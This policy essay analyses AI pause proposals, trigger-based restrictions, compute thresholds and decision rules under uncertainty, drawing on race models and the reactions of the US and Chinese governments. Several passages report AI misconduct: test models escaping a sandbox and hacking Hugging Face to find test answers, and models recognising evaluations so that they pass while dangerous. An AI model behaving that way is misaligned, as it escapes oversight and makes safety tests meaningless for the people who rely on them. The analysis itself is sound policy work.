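| | First country to finish makes everyone safe | Each country stays dangerous until it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
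| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

The two columns differ in what happens once one country has built AI that outperforms top experts. In the first, that country can prevent a catastrophe everywhere, for instance by using its AI to stop the other country's AI. In the second, it can't, and the country that is behind keeps developing AI with weaker safety research, so a pause by one country alone achieves almost nothing. Gan calls the first column an assumption, not a result, and the case for such a pause depends heavily on it.

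If both countries pause for 12 months instead of 24, the risk in the first column is 27 percent, hardly lower than for a one-sided pause of the same length. The main advantage of a mutual pause is that it can last longer without either country overtaking the other.

Some rules that make the leader's own AI safer can make the world more dangerous. Without a rival, a ceiling on monthly risk lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 percent to 65 percent. With a rival racing, under the first column's assumptions, the same ceiling raises the total risk from 80 percent to 97 percent. Requiring researchers to work with models that are some months old, a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day wait, raises the total risk to 87 percent. Both rules cause most of their delay near the end, when the rival can catch up at a dangerous level of ability. Gan gets a lower risk, 41 percent,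 from a rule that spreads the delay over the whole period and moves computing power into safety research.

### Why a mutual pause gets harder to keep

In a mutual pause, each country has to trust that the other has stopped training. Both keep adding computing power, so the later a country secretly resumed training, the faster it would progress. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats at the start of the pause catches up in 12 months. If it waits a year, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, 5.7. The longer the pause lasts, therefore, the less time the leader has to discover the cheating and respond, even though its visible lead hasn't changed.

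Gan uses illustrative payoffs to work out how much inspection would prevent this. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country resumes training and the cheater gets only 1.0. Cheating is no better than cooperating if

q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

where q is the chance of catching the cheater in time. The inspectors need only a 32 percent chance. This is encouraging for supporters of an agreement, but it also means that a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

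As the time to respond shrinks, keeping the chance at 32 percent requires more inspection. Neither country will accept an inspection cost above 1.5 units, the amount it gains by cooperating instead of racing. At the inspection cost Gan assumes, a three-year pause reaches this limit after 18.9 months. Halving that cost would let the agreement last almost the full three years, while doubling it would keep the agreement from starting. An agreement that also required the follower to match the leader's safety research would last 25.5 months, because cooperation would be safer and so worth more.

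By Gan's figures, a fixed two-year pause would hold, but only narrowly. After about month 16, a cheating follower would no longer have time to catch up before the pause ended. But if the leader needed a month to restart its program after catching the cheater, the countries would stop cooperating after 14.8 months. Plan A's five-year pause would need cheaper inspections or better terms.

These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. When he uses the risks from his own scenario, racing is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than resume training. Its threat to respond is therefore not credible, and the agreement works only between about month 6 and month 10. The model also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the main example, a follower that cheats throughout a three-year pause overtakes the leader for a while, but the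 leader still finishes first.

### How Washington and Beijing answered

The two governments best placed to arrange a mutual pause both rejected the call to slow down. Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that the day after Amodei published his proposal on September 12, 2026, Trump said he wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI wins". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, in The Straits Times, reports that by the next day he was calling the idea "a hoax". Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, said companies that found their own models frightening could slow down without anyone's permission. He suspected them of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors.

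China's foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*. The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации* reports that the state newspaper Global Times called the proposal part of a Cold War playbook for holding China back. China's minister of state security linked the proposal to American limits on chip exports.

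Each government therefore saw the slowdown as a gain for the other. Trump expected China to catch up, while Chinese officials and state media expected the United States to lock in its lead. This is close to Tan's race, in which each side thinks about who wins and the shared danger doesn't affect the comparison. Unlike the sides in Tan's model, however, Trump dismisses the danger itself, so evidence that changed his mind might matter more than the model implies.

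Since then, the two governments have agreed on smaller steps. Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September and set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said afterward that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after the two met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent had also expected the countries to compare how they test advanced models before release.

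A hotline between the United States and China could help one country convince the other that a runaway AI system was an accident and not an attack, and shared tests could help them agree on what is dangerous. Both steps could make a later agreement easier, but neither would let them check whether anyone has stopped training AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

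For now, a pause is therefore more likely to be one-sided than mutual. Trump estimates that America leads by at least a year and perhaps a year and a half. If he is right, a one-sided pause would be safer than in Gan's example, where the lead is six months. Trump treats the lead as a reason to keep going, which makes sense if he thinks there is little danger to address during a pause.

Policies that allow a longer one-sided pause can also make a mutual pause harder to achieve. Gan finds that the leader could pause for 13.4 months instead of 12 if the follower's research capacity grew half as fast, for example because its chips were limited, and for 15.2 months if copying were half as fast. On November 16, three days before the meeting in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global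 Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The restrictions may slow China down, but they also support its complaint that American talk of safety is a way to keep it behind.

### The difference between two small probabilities

The pause gains 1.07 units if it has a 6 percent chance of averting a catastrophe (future C) and a 4 percent chance of causing one (future E). If one percentage point moves from C to E, both chances are 5 percent and the pause loses 0.93 units. With the other futures unchanged, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance of C exceeds the chance of E by more than 0.93 percentage points.

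Assuming a worse catastrophe doesn't settle whether the pause is worthwhile. If futures C and E each have a 5 percent chance, the catastrophe averted in C and the one caused in E cancel out, whether each is a loss of 100 units or 1,000, and the choice depends only on the delay. If E is more likely than C, a larger loss makes the pause look even worse.

Nobody can measure these probabilities well enough to be sure of the difference between them. A researcher would need nearly 2,000 trials of each to tell a 6 percent risk from a 4 percent risk by counting outcomes, and an AI catastrophe may happen only once. Modeling doesn't remove the uncertainty either. In Gan's model, the risk after a one-sided pause is either 29 percent or 94 percent, depending on whether the first country to finish can protect everyone else.

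It is easier to judge how a pause's design would change the difference. The next table keeps the danger without a pause at 11 percent and varies only the pause's effect on it. The numbers for the mutual and one-sided pauses are illustrative.

| | Mutual pause | Pause in the table of futures | One-sided pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: AI is powerful and safe | 47% | 45% | 43% |
| C: avertable catastrophe | 6% | 6% | 4% |
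| D: catastrophe either way | 5% | 5% | 7% |
| E: backfire | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Expected value of the pause | 3.03 | 1.07 | −2.87 |

Two people could agree on every figure in the mutual and one-sided columns and still disagree about whether to support a pause, because one expects China to join and the other doesn't. A government that can't estimate the chance that a pause will backfire can still lower it by getting the main rival to join, extending inspections to military data centers, and limiting how quickly companies restart after it ends.

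## Restrictions that bind only when danger appears

The two-year pause takes effect in every future, including those where AI stalls, goes well or becomes dangerous only because careful developers stopped. A government could instead pass a rule that restricts developers only once a test or some other measurement suggests danger. The condition that brings such a rule into force is called its trigger. Adaptive speed limits and risk ceilings also respond to evidence, but a trigger can be as simple as a failed test.

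### How a trigger changes the table

Suppose the two-year pause begins only if an alarm goes off. In futures C and D, where a catastrophe will happen unless something stops it, the alarm has an 80 percent chance of going off. In futures B and E, where AI would have been safe without a pause, the chance is 10 percent. In future A the alarm never goes off. Running the tests reduces the payoff by 0.02 units in every future. The next table multiplies each payoff by its probability and, in the second row, by the chance of an alarm.

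| | A: AI stalls | B: AI is powerful and safe | C: avertable catastrophe | D: catastrophe either way | E: backfire | Cost of testing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional pause | −0.08 | −0.90 | +6.00 | +0.05 | −4.00 | 0 | 1.07 |
| Triggered pause | 0 | −0.09 | +4.80 | +0.04 | −0.40 | −0.02 | 4.33 |

Compared with the unconditional pause, the triggered pause loses 1.2 units in future C because it misses one in five avertable catastrophes, but it saves 3.6 units in future E and about 0.8 in future B. If nothing else changes, the triggered pause does better overall as long as it detects more than about 26 percent of dangerous cases. If it detects 80 percent, it does better until the false alarm rate in futures B and E reaches about 77 percent.

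Most of the improvement comes from future E, where it is also hardest to achieve. In that future, careful developers would have kept a powerful system safe, so the test has to recognize that their safeguards work. A test that measures only a system's capability would go off in B and E as readily as in C. If the test always went off in every future except A, the trigger would gain 1.13 units, hardly more than the unconditional pause.

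The difference is largest for a one-sided pause, which loses 2.87 units if it is unconditional but gains 2.55 units with the trigger. If the alarm is as likely to go off in future E as in future C, the triggered pause loses 1.65 units. A government therefore needs a better test if it can't get its rival to join the pause.

The calculation also assumes that the alarm comes in time and that someone acts on it. If both happen only part of the time in the dangerous futures, the 80 percent detection rate shrinks in proportion. The advantage over an unconditional pause disappears if both happen less than about a third of the time. In Gan's model, a pause that starts very late can even raise the danger.

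An alarm can detect danger without stopping it promptly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the state's complaint, an experimental OpenAI agent escaped its test environment on September 20, 2026. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested the allegation.

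### Testing more than once

A single test can mislead, so Bostrom models a series of them. In his model, when a superintelligent system is ready, its chance of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and nobody knows which. Safety researchers then work on the system and test it each time they have cut the remaining risk by 20 percent. A system with risk r fails each test with probability r.

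Developers start with an average risk estimate of 50 percent. By Bayes' rule, a formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, passing one test lowers the average to about 20 percent and failing one raises it to about 80 percent. Three passes in a row lower it to about 9 percent, even before counting the safety work done between tests.

These tests usually catch the most dangerous systems but don't distinguish well among the rest. A system with an 80 percent risk of killing everyone would pass three tests in a row less than 1 percent of the time, assuming nobody improved it between tests. A system with a 20 percent risk would pass all three about half the time, though most people would consider that risk terrible too.

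In this model, Bostrom says, developers choose a policy instead of a launch date. They launch early if the system keeps passing tests and keep working on it if it keeps failing. Compared with having no tests, this improves the expected outcome, sometimes by shortening the wait and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch.

The improvement looks small, partly because tests are rare. At the rates of safety progress in Bostrom's example with a burst of research, developers would run about three tests in the first two years and then about one every four years. Real developers can test far more often. Bostrom also leaves out that a failed test helps researchers decide what to fix next. But he stresses that testing is worthless unless the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results.

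### What drug regulation teaches about false alarms

Licensing is the reverse of a trigger, because the restriction applies from the start and ends after a good test result. Governments have the longest experience of this with medicines, and economists have argued for half a century about whether drug regulators are too cautious.

In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug works before selling it. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market had since fallen by more than half. He saw little sign that the missing drugs were mainly the useless ones, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. Around the same time, the pharmacologist William Wardell described a "drug lag", in which British doctors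 could prescribe many new medicines earlier than American doctors.

The usual explanation is that officials fear blame, and this fear can also keep a restriction in place too long. Congress holds hearings about a harmful drug, but seldom about a good one that arrives late. Officials will therefore tolerate many false alarms to avoid missing one real danger.

If, as in the table of futures, blocking a safe system loses 2 units and releasing a dangerous one loses 100, an authority should block a system when the chance of an avertable catastrophe is above about 2 percent. Officials who feel ten times as much blame for releasing a dangerous system as for doing equal harm by blocking a safe one would block it above about 0.2 percent. This bias changes their decision only for systems with a risk between 0.2 and 2 percent, but that could include many systems.

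Defenders of the 1962 law reply that the number of new drugs was already falling and also fell in countries that hadn't changed their laws. A federal review of drugs marketed before 1962 also found about three in ten ineffective. So Peltzman probably attributed too much of the decline to the law by comparing the years before and after it, and the old market was worse at weeding out useless drugs than his conclusion implies.

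Later evidence comes from a 1992 law that let the regulator charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. The economist Tomas Philipson and his colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000. That supports Peltzman's view that delay did a lot of harm. But the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues found that drugs approved just before a review deadline had more safety problems later, so faster approval also did harm when it came from hurrying the reviewers.

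False alarms don't always stay hidden, either. In the late 1980s, people with AIDS knew which experimental drugs they were waiting for, protested outside the regulator's offices and won faster access. AI companies and their customers are better placed than most patients to complain. When a government order forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, the loss was visible within hours, and the government soon lifted the order.

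The blogger thezvi considers that order a clear false alarm. According to thezvi's *AI #173*, the supposed jailbreak amounted to asking the model to fix a piece of code, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily find the same weaknesses. If so, switching off Fable 5 kept little from attackers. Withholding a model before anyone has used it attracts much less protest, so a licensing authority might repeat the mistake without hearing about it.

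Amodei thinks drug regulators are too skeptical for the medicines AI will produce. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European system, partly because regulators assume that most candidates don't work and many are unsafe. He wants regulators to prepare to accept computer simulations in place of some trials, while AI itself gets stricter rules. These positions are compatible because a bad drug harms the people who take it and a regulator can withdraw it, so failing to catch a danger is much less serious for a drug than for an AI system that could escape control.

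Some designers of AI rules deliberately accept false alarms. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for a rule that would limit how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than let companies disguise capabilities work as something else. But they reject the simplest definition, which counts everything a company does, partly because it would leave no computing power for safety research. Too many false alarms can therefore make AI more dangerous as well as less useful.

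### Triggers that companies set for themselves

Several developers have published if-then commitments, in which they promise to add safeguards to a model or hold it back if it reaches a certain dangerous ability. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), companies name the abilities in advance and link the test results to decisions about development or release. In one kind of test, novices work through a simulation of part of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and evaluators measure how much that help improves their success.

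Naming the ability in advance lets a company decide what would worry it before it has a finished product to sell, when it has little to lose by admitting a danger. OpenAI's two-week halt over Astra's hacking ability followed this pattern.

A rule that a company sets for itself is weak because the company can change it. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe, and dropped the promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said a unilateral commitment no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Future E rests on the same worry, which may well be a good reason for one company not to stop alone. But it also means the trigger was least dependable in the kind of race that makes a trigger necessary.

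Someone also has to decide whether the condition has been met. Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research by AI. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who reads the report and the policy to mean that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

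Outsiders can't easily check whether the danger that triggers a restriction has appeared. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. But the evidence has several plausible interpretations, and a company that assesses itself in private can choose the one that lets it continue.

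### Computing power as a trigger

Laws need triggers that a company can't reinterpret, and legislators have mostly chosen the amount of computation used in training, an objective number that developers know before they finish a model. It is counted in single arithmetic operations, and 10²⁶ is a one followed by 26 zeros.

| Law | Computing threshold | Revenue threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
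| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Heavier duties above $500 million a year | Safety framework, release reports, incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million a year | Safety framework, incident reports |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | None | Risk assessment, safeguards, incident reports |

Illinois chose the same two figures as California. It also requires annual audits by outsiders, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The American laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing, and crossing the threshold doesn't stop anyone from training or releasing a model. The European Commission, however, can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

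Disclosure has a purpose even when it restricts nothing. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench bad policies and acting too late may leave society exposed. California's law is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. In the table's terms, the law is a small standing cost that could raise the detection rate of a future trigger.

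The revenue threshold spares small companies that cost. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* lists the duties that apply only to larger developers, including publishing a safety framework and reviewing it every year. But a start-up with rich investors and no sales could train a very dangerous model and still avoid those duties, because revenue reflects what a company can afford much more than how dangerous its models are.

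The computing threshold turned out to have a bigger gap. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, company co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better methods instead of more computing power.

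A fixed threshold therefore catches less each year. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two thirds a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 10²⁵ in two years. Legislators chose 10²⁶ to single out the most capable models of the future, but some of those models were trained with fewer operations than that.

If only a quarter of powerful models cross the threshold, in both safe and dangerous futures, and the test applies only to those models, the gain from the triggered pause falls from 4.33 units to about 1.07, which is no better than pausing unconditionally. Lowering the threshold would recover much of the loss. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026, although McCandlish expects this to bring in more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors'. The European law already uses that figure,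 and the Commission can also designate a model below it if it has other reasons to think the model is dangerous.

A lower threshold for computing power imposes little burden as long as crossing it leads only to paperwork or a test. It would be a poor trigger for a pause, because computing power doesn't show whether a powerful model is safe or dangerous. It works better as a first filter for identifying which models need testing.

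### The incident that California's law did not cover

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing offline broke out, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators at Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four days. They think the models were looking for the answers to the test they were supposed to be taking.

California said this event did not meet its law's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, though the law might have been expected to catch it. McCandlish blames reliance on the 10²⁶ figure. The law also defines a critical incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, as Luskin (2025) points out in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. A catastrophic risk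 has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

These definitions spare companies from reporting every malfunction, but they delay the warning until after people are hurt. A near miss is a more useful warning because it comes before anyone is harmed. Airlines report near misses for this reason. OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot" and now wants a broader law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, to catch conduct that could get past another organization's security.

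California relied on older law to sue OpenAI. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the attorney general accuses the company of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. A lawsuit doesn't require legislators to set a threshold in advance, so it can address dangers they didn't foresee. But it comes after the event, and the prospect of one deters a company only from disasters that the courts would survive.

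### What else a trigger could measure

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measurement, pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts the next piece of text after pretraining. A lower loss means a better model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* explains that developers would agree on a limit and not go past it until their ability to monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. A METR researcher quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* considers loss a much better guide than computing power alone because it reflects better methods as well as bigger machines.

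In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the proposal but objects that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on an index of general ability, while its later model o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A limit on loss set between those two values would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

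A limit could also push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to cheat to get high scores if the rewards are faulty. Kaplan would combine several signals, including scores after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and resident outside auditors. This makes it harder for a company to satisfy the rule without being safer, but it also raises the false alarm rate if any one signal can set off the alarm.

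Pachocki expects new abilities to appear as loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but he admits that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Specific tests can detect only the dangers that someone thought of, so they may miss a new one even when a general measure such as loss warns that new abilities are likely.

### Testing before release, as with aircraft

In June 2026, Amodei argued that disclosure alone was no longer enough. He said that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have created useless paperwork and missed the real danger. Once models such as Mythos Preview had shown serious hacking ability, he wanted the United States to regulate AI more like aircraft.

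Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the results were unacceptable, but only for those four dangers and with protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. A public agency could do the testing, or private organizations could under government inspection.

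The design addresses several of the problems above because computing power is only the first filter, someone other than the company runs the tests, and the company can't drop the rule when competition gets harder. The limits on the government's power also make a repeat of the Fable 5 order less likely, though an official could still describe a minor flaw as a cybersecurity danger.

Unlike an aircraft, which becomes dangerous to the public when it flies, an AI model can do damage before its release. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested inside OpenAI. A rule that applies only at release would also miss a company that used an unreleased model to build a stronger one, even though automated research is one of Amodei's four dangers. To cover those cases, the trigger has to apply during training and internal use, as it would under OpenAI's proposed amendment.

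Aviation regulators also rely on learning from failures. The Boeing 737 MAX passed certification, and regulators grounded it in 2019 only after two crashes had killed 346 people. Missing the danger had terrible consequences, but regulators could still learn from the crashes and protect later passengers. The comparison holds for AI accidents of a similar size. Amodei accepts that the most powerful AI systems may come to resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes, and would then need stricter rules.

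### When a model can recognize a test

Every trigger based on testing depends on the system behaving in use as it did in the test. Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, an AI model may be able to tell that it is being tested. If a dangerous model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, its good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

By the table's figures, the risk of catastrophe is about 18 percent if AI becomes powerful. If a test catches 80 percent of dangerous systems and has a 10 percent false alarm rate, a pass lowers the risk to about 5 percent. Suppose a dangerous model recognizes the test half the time, roughly as often as Astra reportedly did, and always passes when it does. Detection then drops to 40 percent, and a pass lowers the risk only to about 13 percent.

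The triggered pause would then gain 1.91 units, still more than the unconditional pause. If the AI recognized three tests out of four, the triggered pause would gain 0.70 units, less than the unconditional pause. Repeating the test doesn't help much, because an AI that recognizes one test will probably recognize similar ones. Bostrom's model treats each result as independent evidence, but ten passes may provide little more evidence than one.

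Pachocki expects models to notice evaluations more often as they improve. The abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains that this matters for triggers because companies justify a release partly by showing that a model's abilities stay below some level, and a test the model has mastered can no longer show that.

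More tests will therefore end without a clear answer, and a rule has to state in advance how to handle those results. OpenAI released Astra when evaluators couldn't determine whether it was safe. Treating every unclear result as a pass lets dangerous systems through, but treating them all as failures stops nearly every powerful system and brings back most of the drawbacks of an unconditional pause, including future E.

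Another option is to monitor models while they do real work, when there is no test for them to recognize. Kaplan thinks that more capable monitoring systems could track specific misconduct, such as escaping a closed environment or tampering with an evaluation, even as models grow. Monitoring detects misconduct only after it has started, so it is much better suited to dangers that begin with small incidents, as the attack on Hugging Face did, than to a system whose first serious failure is a catastrophe.

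## Choosing when the probabilities are unknown

Every expected value in the table of futures depends on probabilities that nobody can measure. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can put probabilities on what might happen, from uncertainty, where they can't. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, thinks some questions about AI involve uncertainty in Knight's sense. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, he doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent.

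One option is to treat all the futures as equally likely. Sunstein calls this essentially arbitrary, and the two-year pause shows why. If each of the five futures has a probability of 20 percent, the pause loses 0.24 units. But future C, the avertable catastrophe, covers both loss of control and deliberate misuse. If we give each its own column, there are six equally likely futures, and the pause gains about 16.5 units, although nothing about the world has changed.

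### Two rules that need no probabilities

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret uses regret instead, the gap between what a policy yields in a given future and what the best policy for that future would have yielded. The decision-maker finds the largest regret for each policy and chooses the policy for which it is smallest. If w(c, s) is the payoff of policy c in future s, the two rules are:

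maximin: choose c to maximize minₛ w(c, s)

minimax regret: choose c to minimize maxₛ [max_d w(d, s) − w(c, s)]

The next table gives the regret of each policy in each future.

| | A: AI stalls | B: AI is powerful and safe | C: avertable catastrophe | D: catastrophe either way | E: backfire | Largest without E | Largest with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year pause | 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 2 | 100 |
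| No restriction | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Minimax regret favors the pause if we exclude future E, in which the pause itself causes the catastrophe. The largest regret is then 2 with a pause and 100 without one. This is the purest form of the argument from unequal errors, because it works however unlikely the catastrophe is. If we include future E, the largest regrets are equal and minimax regret doesn't favor either choice.

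Applying maximin requires a value for each outcome, not just the differences between policies. Suppose a catastrophe counts as −100 and a future without one counts as 0, less any loss from delay. Without future E, the worst outcome is −99 under the pause and −100 under no restriction. Maximin therefore also favors the pause, but only because the pause delays the disaster in future D by two years. With future E, the worst outcome is −100 under both policies, so maximin does not settle the choice either.

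Trivial details can break these ties. If enforcing the pause made every future 0.1 units worse, both rules would favor no restriction. Tossing a coin between the two policies would be even better under minimax regret, because it would halve the largest expected regret to 50 units. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, notes that such randomized rules are optimal in various settings, but finds it hard to imagine a policymaker using one for a whole population.

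A pause that begins only after an alarm is a more practical way to break the tie. With the 80 percent detection rate and 10 percent false alarm rate used earlier, its largest regret is about 20 units, in future C, because the test misses one catastrophe in five. Its regret in future E is about 10 units. A government can calculate these regrets without knowing how likely each future is, but it needs to know how often the test is right.

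A decision maker who chooses a plan by minimax regret may not want to stick to it once the evidence comes in, because the rule protects against the worst case across all the evidence that might have come in, including evidence that never did. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) describes a program that gave people information. Following minimax regret meant withholding that information from 18 subgroups, even though the results passed a conventional test. A reasonable person who had seen those results might well abandon the rule.

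### The precautionary principle

Governments and international bodies often appeal to the precautionary principle when they face uncertain dangers. Under its weak form, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying precautions against serious or irreversible harm. Under its strong form, nobody may go ahead with a risky activity until they have shown that it is safe.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle is already a general principle of international law. They say that this principle and the right to life together oblige governments to regulate AI because it could cause human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how likely that is. Their version is close to the weak form of the principle, which is hard to reject but leaves most of the choice open. A government could satisfy it with either a two-year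 pause or annual audits.

The strong form is more definite, but Sunstein has long objected that it forbids every option, because restrictions create dangers too. Going without a restriction could cause the catastrophe in future C, and pausing could cause the one in future E, so anyone who has to prove a policy safe before choosing it can choose neither. Sunstein thinks the strong form seems to offer guidance only because people overlook some of the dangers. For example, people who picture an AI escaping control will think the principle requires a pause, but those who picture a reckless rival taking the lead will think it forbids one.

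### When to plan for the worst

Sunstein nevertheless defends maximin for some decisions. He starts from three conditions set out by the philosopher John Rawls: people can't assign probabilities, they care little about gaining more than the cautious choice guarantees, and the other options could have outcomes they could hardly accept.

Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, illustrates maximin with a choice between two gambles. One either pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other either pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the $50 gamble is the sensible choice. Gardiner adds that the worst case has to be realistic, because otherwise people would spend their lives guarding against imaginary threats.

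AI doesn't meet the condition about gains. Sunstein says that eliminating its worst cases would also lose "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more." He therefore loosens the test, asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and how much people lose by avoiding it. A two-year pause that could not backfire would give up 2 units of benefit to avoid a loss of 100, which is a strong case for maximin. The case for a permanent ban would be weak if the lost benefits were as large as the catastrophe, which they might be.

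Economists often object that maximin makes sense only for someone infinitely averse to risk, who would give up any gain to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes we know the chance is one in a million. Some economists deny that uncertainty exists at all, arguing that people's choices reveal the probabilities they have in mind. Sunstein answers that his two Labrador retrievers also make choices about strangers and traffic, but this doesn't show that they never face uncertainty.

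He takes two other problems more seriously. First, a society that used maximin against every possible catastrophe could spend everything it had on the first few and have nothing left for a lesser danger that had a 90 percent chance of happening. Second, complete ignorance is rare, since people can often put a risk within a range, such as 1 to 5 percent.

A range of probabilities can be enough to decide. If someone is sure only that future C has a probability of 4 to 10 percent and future E a probability of 0 to 2 percent, the two-year pause is worthwhile anywhere within those ranges. If the ranges are 1 to 10 percent and 0 to 5 percent, whether the pause is worthwhile depends on the exact probabilities.

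Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the chance of a real catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and he includes AI among his examples. "And if we end up taking too many precautions," he writes, "well, so be it." That attitude is fair when the precautions only waste money, but less fair when they might themselves cause a disaster. Sunstein himself remarks that earlier defenders of maximin used nuclear power and genetically modified crops as examples, and that these examples now look "badly out of date".

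Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, applies maximin to AI with fewer reservations. He argues that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, and that governments shouldn't wait for precise estimates of that risk. His example is SB 1047, a California bill, later vetoed by the governor, that would have imposed basic safety requirements on the most advanced models. The argument works well for such requirements because they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe themselves. Extending it to a pause would require showing that the pause is unlikely to backfire.

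### What a demand for proof assumes

Opponents of a restriction often want proof of harm before the restriction begins, and supporters want proof that a system is safe before its release. Both demands imply a judgment about which mistake is worse. *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria* (Tetenov, 2012) shows how to measure that judgment for a common standard of proof, the 5 percent significance test. Under this test, a regulator approves a new drug only if a drug no better than the old one would do so well in a trial less than 5 percent of the time.

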